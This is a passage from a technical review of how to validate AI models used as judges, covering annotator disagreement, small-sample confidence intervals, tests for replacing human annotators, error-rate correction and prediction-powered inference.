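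For example, suppose that 60 of 100 comments are clear cases, and that people consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for the other 40 but pick "not toxic" when they have to choose. Judge A considers the same labels reasonable as people do but picks "toxic" for the 40, so it agrees with people on 60 comments. Judge B considers the 40 plainly not toxic and gets 10 of the clear cases wrong, so it agrees on 90 and scores higher. But if a website wants to hide every comment that most people could reasonably call toxic, judge A can make every decision correctly, while judge B gets 50 wrong (the 40 comments and the 10 clear cases).

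Single-choice ratings can't reveal this problem because they don't record which other labels a rater would have accepted. Researchers can avoid it by writing instructions that leave only one reasonable answer, or by asking people and judges to mark every label they consider reasonable.

An earlier version of the study tested five judges on Civil Comments. That dataset has only single-choice ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then measured how often each judge would make the same decision as people under a rule that hides a comment if at least half would accept "toxic".

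| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Matching decisions, judge with the highest ordinary agreement | Matching decisions, best judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 61% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 20% | 68% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 68% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 30% | 55% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 84% (Mistral Small) |
| 40% | 42% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 100% (Mistral Small) |

With an assumed share of 30%, choosing Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Mistral Small lowers the rate of matching decisions by 34.5%, from 84% to 55%. The earlier version highlights this loss. The published version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, gives the largest loss as 31%.

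The Civil Comments result depends on the assumed share, because ordinary agreement selects the best judge when that share is 20% or less. Guerdan and colleagues argue that 30% is plausible because the corresponding figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Small were 32% and 44%. But the figures for the other three judges were between 4% and 11%, and none of these figures is direct evidence of what people would accept.

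In simulations, random rater error often did less harm than forced choice, because it affected every judge's comparison with the human ratings and changed the judges' ranking less. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than any other change the researchers tested.

### Two reliable panels with unrelated ratings

Noise correction can't help if a panel consistently measures the wrong thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used ratings of the same 1,600 SummEval summaries from three experts and five crowdworkers, with the open model Qwen2.5-32B as the judge. The table shows correlations between average ratings, except in the last row, which compares one crowdworker with the average of the other four.

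| Ratings compared | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One crowdworker and the others | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

For coherence, the ceiling is 0.890 for the experts and 0.911 for the crowdworkers. The corrected correlations are

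$$\frac{0.568}{0.890} = 0.64 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.030}{0.911} = 0.03.$$

The correction barely changes the result for the crowdworkers because their average rating has little noise. A weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowdworkers either. Across six sizes of Qwen model, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

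The crowdworkers' ratings are not useful for comparing the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. Differences between systems explained about 1% of the variance in these ratings, as much as chance would produce, but 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings. Narayanan therefore recommends naming the panel behind any agreement figure and checking whether that panel's ratings distinguish the things researchers want to compare.

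It is unclear what the crowdworkers did measure. Most of the variance in their ratings comes from consistent differences between summaries of the same source article, because the article explained only 11% to 16% of the variance and noise accounts for about another 17%. This is evidence against Narayanan's conclusion that the crowdworkers responded to the article rather than to differences between its summaries.

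A data error could produce this pattern. If the crowdworkers' ratings were attached to the wrong system's summary of the same article, they would still agree with one another but would have almost no relation to the systems or to the experts' ratings. One of Narayanan's checks was to recompute each panel's internal agreement, but that would not reveal such a mix-up because the agreement would stay the same. SummEval also reports almost no correlation between the panels, so any mix-up would have to date from the original data.

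The panels also followed different procedures, so the results don't show that crowdworkers are worse raters than experts. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores. The experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round, which raised their alpha from 0.41 to 0.71. The experts' errors are therefore probably not independent, and the ceiling of 0.890 may be too high. The results also come from news summaries, one family of judges and one prompt template, so the gap may be different for an assistant's answers.

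Few datasets allow the same test, which requires two identifiable panels that rated the same outputs from several systems, with each person's ratings available separately. Of the 13 datasets that Narayanan examined, only SummEval met these requirements for single outputs. DICES has suitable groups of raters, but all its replies come from one chatbot. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 don't identify separate panels, and MT-Bench has too few items.

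## Estimating human judgment from a small labeled sample

A judge that matches people on 27 of 30 answers has an agreement rate of 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. This range is the 95% Wilson interval. For an observed rate $p$ on $n$ independent items, the interval is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

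If the labels are split evenly between yes and no, 27 matches out of 30 are compatible with a kappa between 0.49 and 0.93. Even 30 matches out of 30 are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 89%. Estimating a rate near 90% to within five points takes about 140 labels, and halving that margin takes four times as many.

Papers from 2026 still validate judges with very few labels or a single annotator. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, had expert scores for only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases. A model calibrated on those scores labeled the other 39, so most of the agreement the study reports is with that model. If a judge matched the experts on 13 of the 15 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate would be 62% to 96%.

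*Averaging Bias* (2026) used judges to decide whether each sentence of a summary was faithful to the source document. One annotator checked 492 sentences from 100 summaries, spread over four benchmarks. The paper's method tolerates judge errors up to a threshold. On one benchmark, the threshold was 32.2% and the weakest judge's error rate was 28.6%. The paper reports that the 95% interval for that error rate lies entirely below the threshold. But if a quarter of the sentences came from that benchmark, sampling error alone would put the upper end of the interval at about 37%.

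A larger sample doesn't solve the problem of relying on one annotator. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), one author labeled 504 answers to financial questions. The sample contained all 252 answers on which two judges had disagreed and 252 on which they had agreed. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the author's labels 91.4% of the time and Claude 90.0%. Labeling every disagreement is an efficient way to choose between two judges, because answers on which they agree can't favor either. But without a second annotator, nobody can tell how much of the remaining disagreement is due to the judge's errors and how much to the author's.

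### A test for replacing annotators

Researchers often collect a small sample to find out whether a judge can take over from human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this decision. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, with several labels per item and a record of who gave each one. It runs in six steps:

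1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, measure how well that person's label fits the other annotators' labels, for example by the share of them who chose the same one. Measure the judge's fit to the same labels.
2. Find the share of items on which the judge fits at least as well as the person ($\rho^f$), and the share on which the person fits at least as well as the judge ($\rho^h$). Ties count toward both.
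3. Subtract an allowance $\varepsilon$ from the person's share, because the judge is cheaper.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$. If it is, the judge beats that annotator.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators the judge beats. The judge passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

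The allowance can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the judge matches the other annotators better than annotator A does on 10, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.85 and $\rho^h$ is 0.90. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge passes against A ($t = -3$) even though it did slightly worse. With an allowance of 0.1, it doesn't pass ($t = -1$). *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* sets the allowance at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. A judge that passes against experts may therefore still be noticeably worse than they are.

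Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. No model passed on SummEval or MT-Bench with plain prompts. Adding four worked examples was enough for a pass on SummEval, where GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate rose from 0 to 0.77. The highest average winning rate on MT-Bench was 0.40. MT-Bench items had only about two expert labels each, so leaving one expert out usually left a single label for comparison. A failure there may reflect too little data rather than a bad judge.

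Passing on a whole dataset can also hide failures on parts of it. One dataset contains ratings of ten aspects of the emotional support that language models give to queer teenagers. GPT-4o passed overall, but on four of the aspects no model passed.

To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average $\rho^f$ over the annotators. This average usually ranks judges much as accuracy or correlation does, but on SummEval the order was reversed. Mistral 7B had the highest average, at 0.62, although its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with human ratings. GPT-4o had an average of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced labels. If most summaries get the same high rating, a judge that nearly always gives that rating will often be closer to the panel than a judge whose ratings vary more between summaries.

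### Items with different annotators

Many collections don't meet the test's requirements, because each person rated only a few items or the dataset doesn't identify the raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) found 11 of its 20 datasets unsuitable. Its alternative needs at least three labels per item but not the annotators' identities. It draws items at random with replacement, picks three human labels for each, and computes Krippendorff's alpha. Then it swaps one of the three labels for the judge's and computes alpha again. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than an allowed amount in at least 95% of 300 rounds.

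The allowance is 10% of the human disagreement, or $0.1 \times (1 - \alpha)$, so it is more generous when people agree less. Three labels make three pairs, and swapping in the judge's label leaves one pair of people and turns the other two into pairs of a person and the judge. On a very large sample, a judge that uses each label about as often as people do therefore passes if its agreement with a typical person is above

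$$\alpha - 0.15\,(1 - \alpha).$$

The judge needs about 0.54 to pass when people agree at 0.60, but only 0.08 when they agree at 0.20. If human agreement is below about 0.13, even random labels would pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, but a pass at that level is still weak evidence.

Eighteen models were tested as judges. With step-by-step reasoning, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. With each judge's best prompt, the figure rose to 47%, though choosing the best of several attempts on the same labels favors the judges. On the chatbot safety ratings in DICES, replacing one rater with Gemini 3.7 Flash lowered alpha from 0.20 to 0.06, about as much as random labels would. The much smaller Gemma-3-12B raised it to 0.22. On the helpfulness preferences in MultiPref, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28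 to 0.33.

One image dataset had correct answers that didn't come from the raters being replaced. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical human passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. In simulations, the test accepted 88% of judges that were better than the human annotators with 100 items, and 98% with 200.

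### Correction by known error rates

Many developers need only one number from a judge, such as the share of a model's outputs that are harmful. They can correct the judge's own figure if they know how often it errs. Let $q_1$ be the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags (its sensitivity) and $q_0$ the share of safe outputs that it clears (its specificity). If the true rate of harm is $\theta$, the judge flags a share

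$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge flags 10% of outputs, catches 80% of harmful ones and clears 95% of safe ones. The estimated true rate is $(0.10 - 0.05)/0.75$, or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 67 are harmful and the judge flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 safe ones, which brings the total to 100.

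*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction to AI judges and gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the two error rates as well as in the judge's figure. If the 80% and 95% come from 100 harmful and 100 safe outputs, the interval for the true rate runs from 0 to about 11%, no matter how many outputs the judge scores. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 95%, because most outputs are safe, so a small change in the false-alarm rate changes the number of flags considerably. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of output needs more labels.

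The correction still works if harm becomes more or less common, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the judge clears only 92% of a new model's safe outputs, perhaps because that model discusses risky subjects more openly. If 6.7% of the model's outputs are harmful, the judge flags 12.8%. A developer who reuses the old error rates would estimate the true rate at 10.4% and wrongly conclude that the new model is more harmful.

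In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a severe case of this on biology questions with an answer key. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points.

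The correction's denominator, $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, explains the size of this error. $J$ is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler advises reporting $J$ for each model and checking whether the values differ, but that check can miss a problem. On math questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in $J$ was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

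### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference allows the judge's error rates to differ between models. People label a random sample of a model's outputs, and the judge scores all of them. The average difference between the human and judge scores on the labeled sample is then used to correct the judge's average on the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method under that name in 2023, but Chaganty and colleagues had brought the idea to language evaluation in 2018. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, treat the two methods as equivalent for scoring models.

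For example, suppose a judge accepts 70% of 950 unlabeled answers. On another 50 answers, people accept 30 and the judge accepts 34, so the judge is 8 points too lenient. The corrected estimate is 62%. With $H$ for the human average on the labeled answers, and $A_L$ and $A_U$ for the judge's averages on the labeled and unlabeled ones, a more general version is

$$\hat{\theta} = H + \lambda\,(A_U - A_L).$$

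The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the judge contributes to the estimate. A weight of 1 gives the plain version in the example, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The plain version can be less precise than the human labels alone if the judge is poor. With the best weight, and enough data to estimate it, the method is never less precise than the labels alone.

The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the human and judge scores. If people label $n$ of $N$ items, the best-weighted estimate is as precise as one from

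$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

human labels. With 50 labels among 1,000 items and a correlation of 0.70, that is about 94 labels. The plain version would be worth about 77 if the two sets of scores are equally variable. A judge that matches people on 85% of balanced choices, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench with ties left out, has a correlation of 0.70. Scoring a million items instead of 1,000 would raise the value only from 94 labels to 98. A better judge helps far more, since a correlation of 0.90 would make the same 50 labels worth about 217.

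The table compares the methods on the harm example. Every row assumes a true rate of 6.7%, the same judge, 200 human labels and a practically unlimited number of judged outputs.

| Use of the 200 labels | Approximate 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 harmful and 100 safe outputs, to estimate error rates | 0 to 11% |
| 200 random outputs, ignoring the judge | 4 to 11% |
| 200 random outputs, with prediction-powered inference | 4 to 10% |

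Correcting the judge's scores with its error rates gives a worse estimate here than using the human labels alone. However, a developer can reuse the error rates for other models if those rates are stable across models, while prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each model. Prediction-powered inference also assumes a random sample, so a developer who chose which examples to label based on the judge's verdicts has to weight the labels first.

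The method can't make up for a very poor judge either. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, which fell outside its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points. On the math questions, its estimate was within about a point of the true value.

### High agreement and false findings

Researchers often report that an LLM judge agrees well with people and then run statistical tests on its raw scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this practice in simulations where the systems being compared were equally good. A correct test should give a false positive in about 5% of such cases. With a biased judge whose kappa was 0.81, tests on the raw scores gave false positives in about 37% of cases. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false positive was highest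 when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures.

The risk of mistaking a judge's bias for a real difference between systems is high when the judge is accurate. An accurate judge makes few random errors, so a statistical test can more easily detect even a slight bias toward one system.

Bias in the judge can also hide a real difference. In another of Arawjo's examples, with simulated scores out of 25, new instructions to use plainer language improve a writing tool's feedback by 1.5 points. They also make the feedback shorter, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores, so the raw scores show almost no difference (−0.08 points). Even so, agreement between the judge and a person on 15 items per version is excellent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83. Prediction-powered inference with the person's labels for those items estimates an improvement of 1.43 points,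 with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies the correction to nine common statistical tests. The guidance that comes with it, from September 2026, includes these rules:

- Choose the items for human labeling at random. When two systems answer the same prompts, label the same prompts for both.
- Collect at least 30 labels per condition, such as each model or prompt being compared. The software reports no corrected results below 15.
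- Tune the judge on separate data. Even rewording its prompt after reading its mistakes on the labeled items makes it look more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small.
- Aim for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 with the human labels, which makes each label worth about one and a half. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using.

Thirty labels are enough for the method to work as intended, but not for a precise estimate. With a squared correlation of 0.4, they give at most the precision that 50 labels would give without the judge, so an estimate near 50% would still have a margin of about plus or minus 14 points. Perfect agreement on all 30 labels is a problem because the method then treats the judge as free of error. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items to each condition, one that the judge scores too high by the smallest possible amount and one that it scores too low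 by the same amount, and disclosing this.

### A limit on the savings

Developers most want to reduce human labeling when they evaluate a new model that may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge scores.

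The theorem has three main assumptions: scores are yes-or-no, such as correct or incorrect; the human labels come from a random sample; and the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average whatever errors the judge makes. A slightly weaker version of the limit holds for judges that give graded scores.

An example shows why the limit exists. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge recognizes 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge rejects 9 of the 10 that are wrong, but also 9 of the 90 that are right. Half of its rejections are mistakes, so they give little information about how often the model fails. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones is 0.39, so each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth about 1.6 human labels used alone.

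The limit matters particularly for harmlessness. If 97% of a model's answers are safe, a safety judge that is right 95% of the time is less accurate than the model, and the theorem applies. The limit matters less for win rates, because a judge can easily be right more often than a model that wins half its comparisons. A judge that matches people on 90% of balanced choices makes each human label as informative as up to 2.8 labels used without the judge.

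In experiments on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found that automatic judging cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies equally to newer ones because it depends on how the judge compares with the evaluated model.

Dorner and colleagues show that, without correction, a judge with an agreement rate of $r$ can misstate a model's score by up to $1 - r$ in either direction. At 85% agreement, it could understate one model's score by 15 points and overstate another's by 15, so only a true gap of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. A judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose it grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. Better models then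 differ only in giving more correct answers to questions the judge got wrong. The judge marks those answers as errors, so better models get lower scores.

### Errors in the human labels

All these methods take the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure. A correction therefore moves the judge's average toward the raters' average, even when the judge was closer to the truth. For example, Hosking's crowdworkers found factual errors in far fewer assertive answers than the researchers did. If the researchers were right, prediction-powered inference with the crowdworkers' labels would move a perfect judge's estimate of the error rate from about 24.6% to about 2.2%.

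Careless labeling can also bias the result. If 3% of outputs are harmful and raters mislabel 5% of both the harmful and the harmless ones, they will label 7.7% of outputs harmful. Collecting more labels narrows the confidence interval around 7.7%, which makes the wrong figure look more certain.

The choice of raters also affects how useful a judge appears. On SummEval, scores from Narayanan's judge tracked the experts' ratings but not the crowdworkers'. With 1,000 summaries scored by the judge, 50 expert labels would give an estimate as precise as 61 to 77 expert labels alone, depending on the quality rated. Fifty crowdworker labels would give about the same precision as they would without the judge, because the method would give its scores almost no weight. The calculation would not show which panel was the right one to follow.

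A developer who trusts specialists more than crowdworkers can apply the same correction to crowdworkers' ratings. Dorner and colleagues note that their results hold for any cheap score, including crowdworkers' ratings used in place of experts'. If crowdworkers rate 1,000 answers, specialists rate a random 50 of them, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.70, the combined estimate is about as precise as one based on 94 specialist ratings alone. It will still be wrong if the specialists' instructions define the wrong target or force a choice between labels that are both reasonable.
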